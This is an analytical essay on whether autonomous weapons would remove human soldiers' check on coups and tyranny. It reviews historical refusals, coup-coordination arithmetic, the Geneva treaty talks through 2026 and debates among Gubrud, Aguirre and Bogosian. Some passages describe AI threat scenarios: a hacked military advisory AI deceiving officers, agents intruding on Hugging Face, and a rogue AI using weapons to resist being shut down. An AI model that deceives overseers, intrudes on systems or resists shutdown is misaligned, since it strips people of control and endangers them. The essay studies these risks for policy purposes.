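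A general's refusal to take part changed little about the 1989 crackdown in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, would not lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him, and a military court later sent him to prison. The leaders had declared martial law two weeks before the crackdown, which gave them time to replace him and bring in more troops. On the night of 3 June, his army went in under other officers, alongside units from much of the country, and troops shot their way through the city, killing at least hundreds of people.

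Reserve Police Battalion 101 is a harder case for anyone who relies on conscience. In July 1942 the battalion, made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg, was ordered to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Others dropped out after the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those assigned to shoot carried on. A participant in the LessWrong debate cited the battalion as proof that 97 percent of ordinary Germans would shoot civilians. That is roughly the share who did not accept the first offer, so it doesn't account for the men who stopped later. It is still a terrible figure, especially as those who refused suffered no serious punishment.

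A few famous cases cannot show how often soldiers refuse, but they differ in ways that probably matter. In Seoul, Moscow and Algiers, the soldiers could point to another authority with a good claim to their obedience, such as a parliament or an elected president. Xu and the policemen in Poland had no such authority to point to. The cases also differ in how long the leaders could wait. The plotters in Seoul needed their orders carried out within hours, so delaying had the same effect as refusing, while the Chinese leadership had time to find more willing troops.

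The soldiers' targets also differed. Yoon's troops faced their own elected representatives, while the victims at Józefów were foreigners whom years of propaganda had taught the policemen to despise. This supports the point from 2013 that soldiers are less willing to attack their countrymen, though some soldiers did so in Beijing. Human soldiers therefore protect better against a sudden coup in a democracy than against an established dictatorship, and they may offer no protection to a minority that the public already hates.

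### Ten commands

The number of people whose help a plotter needs can matter as much as how willing they are. Suppose that a plot succeeds only if ten military commands all comply, and that each complies with probability 0.5, whatever the others do. The chance of success is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. If obedient machines replace seven of the commands, only three human decisions remain, and the chance rises to 0.5^3, or 12.5 percent, which is 128 times as high.

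Real commands influence one another's decisions. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh and one of Forethought's sources, treats a coup as a coordination problem within the army. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters who seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won can make the claim true, because officers who believe it stop resisting. De Gaulle's broadcast worked the same way against a coup, because every soldier who heard it knew that the others had heard it too.

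Suppose the plot looks likely to succeed half the time, and each command then complies with probability 0.9. The other half of the time it looks likely to fail, and each complies with probability 0.1. Each command still complies half the time overall, but the chance that all ten comply is about 17 percent (half of 0.9^10, plus a negligible amount). If seven of the ten are automated, it rises to about 37 percent. Human soldiers are a much weaker safeguard in this version, and automating most of them roughly doubles the danger instead of multiplying it by 128.

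The plot's chances also depend on how many commands it needs. If any three of the ten were enough, and they decided independently, the plot would succeed about 95 percent of the time without any machines. This is closer to a coup by a few battalions, which only needs the rest of the army to stay in barracks. Passive resistance worked in Seoul because Yoon's plan required many people to act quickly. Against a small, fully loyal robot force, soldiers who did nothing would be helping the usurper, and some of them would have to fight to stop the coup.

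AI could also make a coup easier without robot soldiers, because a coup is partly a coordination problem. Forethought imagines an army that still consists of people but relies on one AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack the system and have it tell every officer at the same time that the coup has wide support and is already over. Each officer can still refuse to go along, but now thinks that nobody else will. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not prevent this. Prevention would also require some restriction on decision-support systems, or at least enough independent sources of advice that no single one could mislead the whole army.

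### Armies that overthrow governments

The obvious objection to trusting soldiers is that they carry out most coups. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites used force or threatened it. In many of these, troops followed their officers against the government. The South Korean army, whose officers stalled in 2024, had carried out coups in 1961 and 1979. Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders evidently depends on how they have learned to think about their duty, which can change within a couple of generations.

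Some countries would lose more than others by automating their militaries. Coups have been rare in stable democracies, where most officers expect to obey the elected government and would need a strong reason to turn on it, so these countries have a valuable safeguard to lose. Where generals regularly depose presidents, robots that obeyed the elected government might prevent some coups, but they would also obey a president who cancelled the next election.

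### Who fuels the drones?

Machines need people to look after them, and those people can refuse too. Bogosian doubts that autonomous weapons would add much to domestic tyranny, and is one of several sceptics who think the fear of robot armies overlooks practical matters. A participant in the 2013 debate pointed out that deciding to fire is only a small part of what an armed force does, since someone still has to fuel, load and launch the drone. He gave figures of about 100 support staff for an F-16 fighter, 168 for a Predator drone and 180 for the larger Reaper, which suggests that drones make a commander depend on more people.

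Others disputed the comparison. The Predator figure counted the people needed to keep one aircraft up for 24 hours, while the F-16 figure covered a single mission. An F-16 can stay up for only three or four hours, so keeping one in the air all day would take at least six missions. Drones therefore need more people per aircraft but probably fewer per hour of flying. The sceptic's side replied that the number per aircraft matters more for air combat, while the number per hour matters for surveillance and for attacks on hidden ground targets. A usurper trying to control a city would mostly want the second kind of flying. The Predator had remote human pilots and analysts, so the figures are little guide to how many people would be needed for machines that do that work themselves.

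The safeguard depends even more on what the support staff know. A pilot over the parliament can see what he is about to attack, but a mechanic who fuels a drone may not learn where it is going until it is too late to refuse. The people who build the machines are even further removed from their use. One participant guessed that a robot army might take as many workers as Microsoft and Boeing then employed, about 270,000, and compared this with the 120 million Americans fit for military service. Another objected that the actual armed forces numbered only a few million, so the share was about 5 percent, not 0.2 percent. On either figure, a usurper would need the help of far fewer people than with a human army, and most of them would have done their part years before he tried to seize power.

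The debate also covered whether a usurper could force ground crews to help. The sceptic found this absurd, since the usurper would be threatening the crews with drones that they themselves had to launch. If he sent drones from another base, he would be starting a civil war within his own forces, which he could do with rifles. The reply was that a small loyal group with a few drones could force a second crew to work, then use the larger fleet to force a third. This seems possible but slow, and each new crew would have a chance to sabotage the aircraft. Ground crews are a real check for as long as drones need them, but Forethought's scenarios remove that check by assuming that robots can also do the maintenance.

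### Rulers who fear their own soldiers

If human soldiers limit a ruler's power, the ruler has a reason to replace them. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect this to push authoritarian states toward military AI. Autonomous systems would make such a regime less dependent on soldiers who might challenge it, and would give its leaders tighter control over operations. Russia and China may also want machines because their working-age populations are shrinking, which will leave them with fewer recruits.

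Hill and Gerras reason from incentives and give no example of a regime that has bought a weapon for this purpose. Jordan's point about robots with minds of their own also suggests that a dictator who distrusts his generals may not trust a machine he doesn't understand, or the engineers who built it. But the incentive is plausible and fits the long history of foreign palace guards.

The rulers whom soldiers most need to restrain are the least likely to keep AI out of their armies, which is a problem for the proposal. A treaty would require them to give up military AI systems that could protect them against their own troops. A democracy could still restrict its own forces and keep the safeguard for its own citizens, whatever other states did. Hill and Gerras instead want the United States to lead in developing these systems so that it can negotiate from strength. They expect arms control to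 fail to stop the systems, though it might still prevent a destabilising arms race.

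## Banning autonomous weapons as a first limit on machine power

Hill and Gerras are pessimistic about arms control, but states have been attempting one form of it since 2014, in Geneva talks that cover only autonomous weapons. Most supporters of a treaty want it to protect civilians. A few also hope it will be the first of several limits on the power of machines.

### Gubrud's red line

In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, the physicist Mark Gubrud, who wants to ban machines from deciding to kill, accepts that human error was probably decisive. But he thinks part of the problem was that the crew relied on a complex automated system when they had little time and only uncertain signs of an attack.

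His job was to propose arms control for nanotechnology, the engineering of very small machines. He saw no point in banning tiny versions of existing weapons, so he looked for things no weapon had been able to do before, such as deciding by itself to kill. When he began to talk about banning weapons that could do this, most people stared at him, and military people angrily denied that anyone would consider such weapons.

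Gubrud chose the line partly because he expected the public to accept it. A 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter later found that Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one, with military personnel among the most opposed. Gubrud also wanted a line that would not move as the technology improved. He concedes that a clever weapon could sometimes kill fewer people than a crude one, and thinks people could argue endlessly about how often. A ban that depended on the answer could be challenged each time the software improved. He therefore argues that states can declare machine decisions to kill unacceptable without first proving any scientific or legal claim.

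Gubrud's other reason is speed. Once one side's weapons react faster than people can, the other side has a strong motive to let its own do the same. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States might need to "delegate authority to machines" because people could not keep up. Commanders could still issue orders, but the weapons would already have acted. Gubrud most fears that automated forces could start a war by accident. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, suggested keeping people in the network as a fail-safe. Gubrud answers that the weapons might be fighting before anyone had resolved a false alarm.

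The *Vincennes* is an awkward example for a ban because people made the decision to fire. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A rule against machine decisions would not have changed the outcome. The case better supports Gubrud's point about speed, since it shows how little protection a person's approval may provide when he has only a few minutes and is mistaken about what is happening. Gubrud does not claim that a ban would be enough. But the crew could at least have noticed the mistake, and people in another incident might notice one.

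### A treaty as practice

In 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre took the idea of a first limit further. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He was writing for people who worried about human extinction but thought autonomous weapons were a minor problem.

Aguirre mainly argued that governments need practice in agreeing on limits for AI. He expected that they would one day have to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Rivals would have to cooperate on something secret and militarily valuable, and each would fear that the other was ahead. Autonomous weapons present the same difficulties on a smaller scale. The OECD and other bodies that write rules for civilian AI get no practice with the hardest part, because they deliberately leave out military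 questions to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons also looked like the easiest case available, because the public disliked them, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and no strong interest group was yet pushing for them.

That last condition has weakened, which makes the treaty a harder first exercise than it was. A critic warned Aguirre at the time that defence companies could become such a group, and Fujimoto and Benz now describe a growing coalition of weapons makers and AI companies.

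Aguirre also argued that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, meaning that one person can use them to kill many people without the help of an army or similar organisation. He imagined small explosive drones that find their own victims. He estimated a cost of $400 per death, assuming that each drone costs $100, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the total. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear weapon. The critic replied that drones this cheap fly only about 100 metres, and that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles and would soon hear the explosions. Aguirre answered that this assumed attackers would improve little while defenders prepared everywhere. The costs remain speculative, but the definition is still useful because it describes a weapon that removes the need for willing soldiers.

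Aguirre's remaining reason was that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely to start and spread, possibly leading to nuclear war. He would first ban weapons that hunt people, exempt automatic defences against missiles, and let negotiators decide how to treat the rest.

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, two writers who share Aguirre's worry about advanced AI, were not persuaded. Pace put the chance at 30 percent or more that the first very powerful AI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, and he did not think a treaty about warfare was a suitable tool for governing AI developed that way. Aguirre agreed that this could happen and would make the treaty less relevant, but he said nobody knew how AI would develop, so it made sense to prepare for several possibilities. Events since then have mostly fit the scenario Pace described. The agents that broke into Hugging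 Face belonged to a commercial developer, and no ban on autonomous weapons would have applied to them.

Pace also doubted that anyone could define exactly what a ban should cover. He said that requiring a person to approve each attack might achieve nothing if that person simply pressed "confirm" without understanding what the system was doing. He compared the task to banning fake news from social media, where the rule is easy to state but nobody can say exactly what it covers. Aguirre thought the comparison was fair but that difficulty was no reason to give up. He said that experts with very different views had produced plenty of good ideas when his institute brought them together.

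Pace and Aguirre disagreed more sharply about goodwill. Pace feared that a useless treaty would use up the willingness of governments and companies to accept rules, just when more important rules for AGI were needed. Aguirre saw no reason to think this willingness was limited, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Pace then explained that he meant the relationship between regulators and the people they regulate. He argued that if AI companies had to obey a burdensome and pointless rule, they would reasonably expect more of the same and resist.

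Habryka objected more broadly that most regulation does more harm than good, because laws have to be simple and hard to evade, and many problems don't have such solutions. He criticised the institute for spreading dramatic videos before it had shown that any particular rule would work. He also used the idea of a rehearsal against Aguirre, arguing that people who want to be trusted with rules for AGI must show that they can tell good rules from bad ones, so a bad weapons treaty would make it harder to regulate AGI later.

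Aguirre replied that armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever happens, so the choice is which policy to have. He thought arms control was a better comparison than domestic regulation, and cited the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty as successes. Habryka didn't see the Outer Space Treaty as a success, because legal experts had told him it was too vague to last and he thought it hindered industry in space. A defender of the treaty pointed out that it dates from 1967, before anyone had landed on the Moon, and that governments could have updated it. Habryka thought their failure to do so was predictable, since abolishing a rule is much harder than making one.

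The biological convention is a mixed example too. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to discover it. A treaty can thus make a weapon disreputable without making every government give it up. Neither side in the debate had evidence of how often arms treaties backfire. Habryka's demand for a specific proposal was reasonable, though, and diplomats have written one since 2020.

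### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Experts first met under the convention to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and their third meeting, in 2016, recommended a formal group of governmental experts. In 2018, 88 countries took part in the talks and 26 of them opposed such weapons, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. Russia, the United States and Israel did not support the 26. In 2019 the states accepted some general principles, including that people must always remain responsible for the use of these weapons. But a review conference in 2021 only sent the subject back to the experts,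 Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, was more hopeful. Its closing statement to the conference said that most states were now ready to give up the autonomous weapons that posed unacceptable risks.

In 2023 the members asked the experts to draft a "set of elements" of an agreement, leaving open the main dispute, which was whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. It spent much of that time on defining autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, counted four versions of the definition in one week of 2024, when China, Russia, Turkey and the United States considered a definition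 essential to any progress.

The GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defines autonomous weapons by what they can do without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous because a person steers them and decides when to fire.

By August 2026 the draft had become fairly demanding. It would have forbidden the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and it would have required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) valued its practical guidance on human judgement and control.

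The experts adopted a weaker text by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states had removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. They had also narrowed the references to international law to cover only the laws of war. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on changes and also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The final text still says that obeying the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

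The governments explained their positions at a preparatory meeting a week later, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in an automatic transcript. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and argued that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States praised the new definition and the passages on human judgement, and asked for several more years of technical work along with voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law. A Pentagon spokesperson, quoted in Dawn's *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags*, was not convinced that existing law is insufficient. India wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria replied that another round of discussion would not settle anything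 the experts had left open.

China said little beyond asking for a next step that everyone could accept. At the review conference in November, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. This may commit China to less than it seems. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they had every feature on a list, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would require China to give up almost nothing.

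Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the conference with a proposal to begin negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its 128 votes. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. But the supporters did not all want the same thing. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* records that France and Germany had earlier joined 40 other states in calling the draft ready to negotiate. Yet Antena 3 lists both among the countries that argued in November for a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France also sought a compromise that would mix binding and non-binding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva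 Talks Collapse*.

Russia spent much of the week on procedure. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union, which forced the delegates into informal sessions, and it later demanded changes to unrelated passages of the report. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were obstructing on purpose, while the Americans were looking for a compromise. But the American proposal allowed five years for negotiations that the ICRC wanted to finish in one. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have negotiated other treaties in 15 months.

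The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not promise that it would be binding. The experts will recommend whether it should be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. She is right, but Russia or the United States can still prevent one in 2028 by withholding its consent.

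Meanwhile, autonomous weapons are spreading. Dawn cites a Future of Life Institute count of roughly 200 autonomous weapon systems deployed across Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. According to the institute's data, Russia has sent about 3,000 Veter drones to Ukraine, and these can detect and attack targets by themselves. It is unclear how often these weapons attack without a person's approval, because armed forces seldom publish such details.

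So far, the talks have gone badly as a rehearsal for governing AGI. They have produced a shared vocabulary and a draft, and diplomats from hostile states have worked through technical questions together. But twelve years of work under a consensus rule have led to a text that the most reluctant members weakened in about 15 hours. Anyone planning a treaty on AGI might conclude that it should not depend on unanimity.

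States that want a treaty could leave the convention and write one among themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In September, Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa opposed moving the subject to another forum or splitting it between forums. A treaty without the largest military powers would do little to limit those powers' weapons. It would still keep human soldiers in the armies of the states that joined, which is valuable if the danger is a coup at home.

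### What a ban would leave alone

A treaty on autonomous weapons would protect the human check at one point, the moment of attack. Soldiers who refused or delayed at that point have helped to stop coups, as in Seoul in 2024. How much a treaty protected this check would depend on details that negotiators have given little attention, because they are thinking about war rather than coups.

A seizure of power is usually not a war in the legal sense, and the convention does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. If autonomous weapons had landed at the National Assembly in Seoul instead of special forces, a protocol under this convention would probably not have covered them. The September changes made this gap harder to close, since international law as a whole includes human rights law, which does apply when a government uses force at home. A rule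 about use in war would also let states keep the weapons, and a usurper could then use them. To protect citizens from their own government, a treaty would have to forbid states to make or own the weapons, but the experts deleted the references to design and development.

It also matters which weapons a ban covers. In Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), Cordula Droege, a senior ICRC official, calls for red lines, above all against machines that target human beings, rather than a ban on every autonomous weapon. Aguirre would start in the same place. This is the right priority against a usurper, who has to deal with crowds, legislators and disobedient soldiers, but it does less against a rogue AI. An army could give up every weapon that targets people and still rely on autonomous missiles and drones to destroy vehicles, ships and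 aircraft. A rogue AI that took over those weapons could fight off the troops who came to shut it down.

Most military AI would fall outside even a strict ban on autonomous weapons. Aguirre began his case by setting aside cyberweapons and AI that helps people with strategy or identifying targets. The Israeli army has used AI to draw up target lists in Gaza, but such a system is not an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike, even after only a brief review. A ban would not affect planning and command software, and an army could still use AI to break into computers or watch its own personnel. With good enough surveillance, a ruler could identify the officers most likely to refuse an order and replace them before giving it.

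The deleted requirement to check targets would have narrowed the gap, since it concerned what a person does with an AI's suggestion. Existing law may already require something similar. In a legal analysis, Sari (2026) argues that an attacker's duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. If that is right, existing law, which the United States and Russia consider sufficient, may restrict autonomous weapons more than either government would like. But Sari also examines how people and machines could divide verification between them, so the duty may not always require a person to check the target just before the attack.

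### A rival's interest in human officers

The strongest military powers have resisted a treaty because they see human control as a concession that would benefit others. In a different bargain, each state would insist on human control of its adversary's forces. It would accept limits on its own machines because it wanted the enemy's officers to be able to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that even enemies can both gain from an agreement, since war can leave both worse off. Fujimoto and Benz base their general case for arms control on this idea, which also supports this bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and warheads on the same basis, without trusting each other.

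This reasoning supports wider limits than those under discussion in Geneva. A government has more to fear from software that advises its rival on a nuclear launch than from a single drone without an operator. The largest powers appear to recognize this. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Antena 3, the United States said during the 2026 conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. Neither statement gives either country a way to verify what the other is doing.

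Fujimoto and Benz do not expect a quick treaty. They think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. Private companies lead its development, unlike that of nuclear weapons, which governments led, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Older agreements are also lapsing. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals tell each other what they are doing without promising to stop. The voluntary exchanges that the American delegation requested in September would be a modest example.

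The bargain also has two weaknesses that Schelling's logic cannot fix. Human control would make an enemy slower and easier to beat, so each side will suspect the other of wanting it for that reason. A foreign rival also cares much more about what officers do in an international crisis than about whether they would refuse to fire on their own parliament, so an agreement between rivals could require human control of missiles but still let robots police the streets.

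## The case for letting militaries use AI

Kyle Bogosian, a former artilleryman, wrote *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations for a ban. He disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, and said it had not changed his opinions. In *On AI weapons* (2019), published under the name kbog, he concluded that autonomous weapons would probably do more good than harm, though he thought a neutral view was also reasonable. He also thinks a very advanced AI would not need an army's weapons.

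Much of Bogosian's case rests on what soldiers do in practice. Infantry often fire at positions rather than at people they have identified, and they follow rules of engagement that he compares to an algorithm. In the artillery, an officer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crews shoot. Nobody in this chain considers whether the killing is right. When innocent people die, the army often blames a commander for bad procedures, and Bogosian thinks it could deal with a machine's errors the same way. Like one participant in the 2013 drone debate, he stresses that human soldiers commit atrocities unprompted, and he thinks engineers could build machines free of anger, lust and fatigue.

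This is a good answer to people who think soldiers weigh every shot, but a weaker one to people who value soldiers as a check on rulers, because that check depends on how soldiers respond to a few extraordinary orders. The troops in Seoul in 2024 had presumably followed routine orders for years before some of them held back from enforcing martial law.

### Do armies wait until the machines work?

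Bogosian's central premise is that armies will replace soldiers with machines only once the machines perform well. No commander wants a weapon that cannot tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, and Bogosian reasons that a machine that can tell those apart could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. This ability would help less against fighters who wear no uniform.

In the case of the Patriot air defence system, the US military did insist on competence, as Bogosian expects, but only after people had died. Paul Scharre recounts in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People were in the loop both times, but the automation was part of why they didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

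Recent American policy casts further doubt on the premise. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered its leading AI projects to report progress every month and to let users demonstrate a first version within six months. It gave each military department 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow quickly. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has also promised to remove barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department's strategy for measuring success by how quickly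 the forces adopt AI rather than by how reliable it is.

An army in this much of a hurry may well field machines before they work well. Commanders will still have a strong reason to reject weapons that kill their own troops, so Bogosian's premise is most likely to hold for that kind of error. They have less reason to notice errors that harm foreign civilians, and almost no reason to reject a weapon for being too obedient.

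Bogosian also expects militaries to automate slowly. Gunsmiths in Germany made revolvers in the sixteenth century, he writes, but armies did not widely adopt repeating firearms until the nineteenth. Automatic loaders for tanks are more than half a century old, and most industrial countries still don't use them. Destroyer crews shrank only from about 350 to 250 in the 70 years after the Second World War. If military AI spread at that pace, human soldiers would remain a check for decades even without a ban.

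The war in Ukraine suggests a faster pace of change. Mark Milley, the most senior American officer until 2023, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, describe two armies under constant observation, each often disrupting the other's communications and racing to overcome its defences with new technology. Schmidt has a commercial interest, since his company Swift Beat agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with drones. But jamming gives both sides an obvious reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Much of this change is in software, which an army can install far more quickly than it can replace a fleet of tanks.

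### Is campaigning worth the effort?

Bogosian argues in a 2019 essay that even people who dislike autonomous weapons should not campaign against them in public. The campaigns mostly influence Western democracies, so he fears that they weaken those countries against Russia and China. They also affect systems that a ban would not cover. For example, Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, even though people supervised the strikes for which Maven supplied targeting data. Bogosian would rather opponents worked directly on a treaty or on safety and ethics standards. He thinks armed forces could be a good place to develop such standards, because machines that kill will face stricter demands than any others.

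The physicist Anthony Aguirre wanted a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons as practice for governing more powerful AI. In the discussion of his essay, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, Bogosian argued that turning public opinion against the weapons in English-speaking countries before a treaty exists amounts to those countries giving them up alone. Aguirre found this argument very strange, because a government that wants an agreement has to be willing to say that the weapons are a problem and that it could do without them.

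Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* describes work that may have been worthwhile. The charity, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, funded talks on AI between American and Chinese representatives before Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The order of events does not show that the talks caused the statement, and the charity has an interest in believing that its grants worked. But Bogosian recommends something similar to these quiet meetings, so the two sides disagree more about publicity than about diplomacy.

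Other supporters of military AI think that fear distorts the debate. An essay in War Room (2024) uses risk expert David Ropeik's list of 13 features that make people more afraid of something, and finds that advanced AI has eight of them, including a lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. Both are also sensible reasons for caution, so the list explains why people are afraid without showing that they are wrong.

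### What Bogosian concedes about power at home

Several readers objected that the 2017 essay dealt almost entirely with war between states. Geoffrey Miller imagined a president who loses an election but still holds the codes to an "invincible robot army". Human soldiers and Secret Service agents would normally escort him out of the White House, but the robots would remove the agents instead. Bogosian replied that machines able to organise large formations would probably need general intelligence, so people could demand that these machines have a decent moral compass. Another reader pointed out that many narrow machines might organise the formations together without any of them having a moral compass.

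Lee Sharkey worried that rulers with such weapons could easily crush dissent. Bogosian answered that lethal force is a small part of controlling protests, and that a government facing a rebellion mostly needs intelligence and legitimacy, which robots would not give it. He added that peaceful resistance works better than violence. A reader objected that peaceful movements often succeed by getting members of the regime to defect, as the political scientist Erica Chenoweth had found, and that a regime that relied on robots would have fewer members who could. Bogosian accepted in 2017 that an army of generally intelligent robots would free leaders from worrying about the loyalty of their troops, but he thought this was too speculative to plan for.

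Two years later he thought that critics should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. He pointed out that soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and that the police and military had made Bolivia's president step down. For the time being, he supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, similar to one Forethought later considered.

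Bogosian still saw only weak reasons to expect revolutions to become harder. Research by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, and he expected robots to alienate people in the same way. Specialised machines may also be less useful to a frightened ruler than the soldiers they replace. An automatic air defence system, for example, cannot guard a palace against a crowd as a gun crew could. He even expected states with autonomous weapons to commit somewhat less mass killing, because people ordered to carry it out have seldom refused and have often added cruelties of their own.

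The history of Reserve Police Battalion 101 supports Bogosian on that last point. But when a reader pressed him, he conceded that any gain in stability would go disproportionately to bad regimes, since liberal states are less likely to use the weapons for policing. He also allowed for a small chance of severe autocracy. His view of the danger rulers pose to their own citizens is therefore fairly close to that of the advocates of restriction. They would guard against it by keeping human soldiers, while he would let the army automate but forbid it to use the machines at home.

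### Would an army without AI become the weaker side?

Another objection is that the safeguard is self-defeating. It relies on armed forces to overrule dangerous machines, but it lets civilian AI advance while those forces do not. If this goes on long enough, the machines will be stronger than the forces that are supposed to check them.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes a similar argument about the US government as a whole. A government that falls behind on AI may be unable to test advanced models, supervise AI agents or stop cyberattacks, and AI companies may take increasingly important actions that regulators do not understand. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that is always two years behind will fall further behind in absolute terms. If some measure of capability doubled every year, for example, that agency would always have a quarter of the leaders' capability.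 An agency that stopped adopting AI would have about a thousandth of it after ten years.

Forethought also warns that a government that has avoided AI may adopt it in a hurry during a crisis, with little time for testing and few experts of its own. The same could happen to an army if a ban on military AI ended in a crisis, which is a serious problem for any ban that might not last.

But the gap Forethought describes is mainly in civilian agencies. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that adoption sped up considerably between 2023 and 2025 but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. The argument therefore supports better-equipped regulators more directly than it supports robot soldiers.

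How far this argument applies to an army depends on the task. Detecting a rogue system probably does require AI, since people cannot read everything that thousands of agents do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* includes threat detection among the tasks in which AI could help defenders. However, soldiers do not have to run that AI. Hugging Face found the agents in its systems largely with its own AI, and a company or civilian agency could do the same and then call the army.

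An army has to trust its own networks, so it cannot leave all of its cyber defence to others. In its assessment of threats up to 2027, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre expects that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the next decade. That judgement covers organisations in general. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* adds that in the near term AI is making it easier and faster for attackers to find weaknesses. An army that refused to use AI even to protect its networks could lose its communications before it deployed any troops.

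Speed matters against an enemy that has machines that fight. Rodriguez's guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast explains that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually. AI could coordinate far more units at once while reacting to the enemy. Scharre expects large drone swarms to overwhelm any defence that relies on human reactions. If a company secretly built such a swarm, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, soldiers without automatic defences would probably lose.

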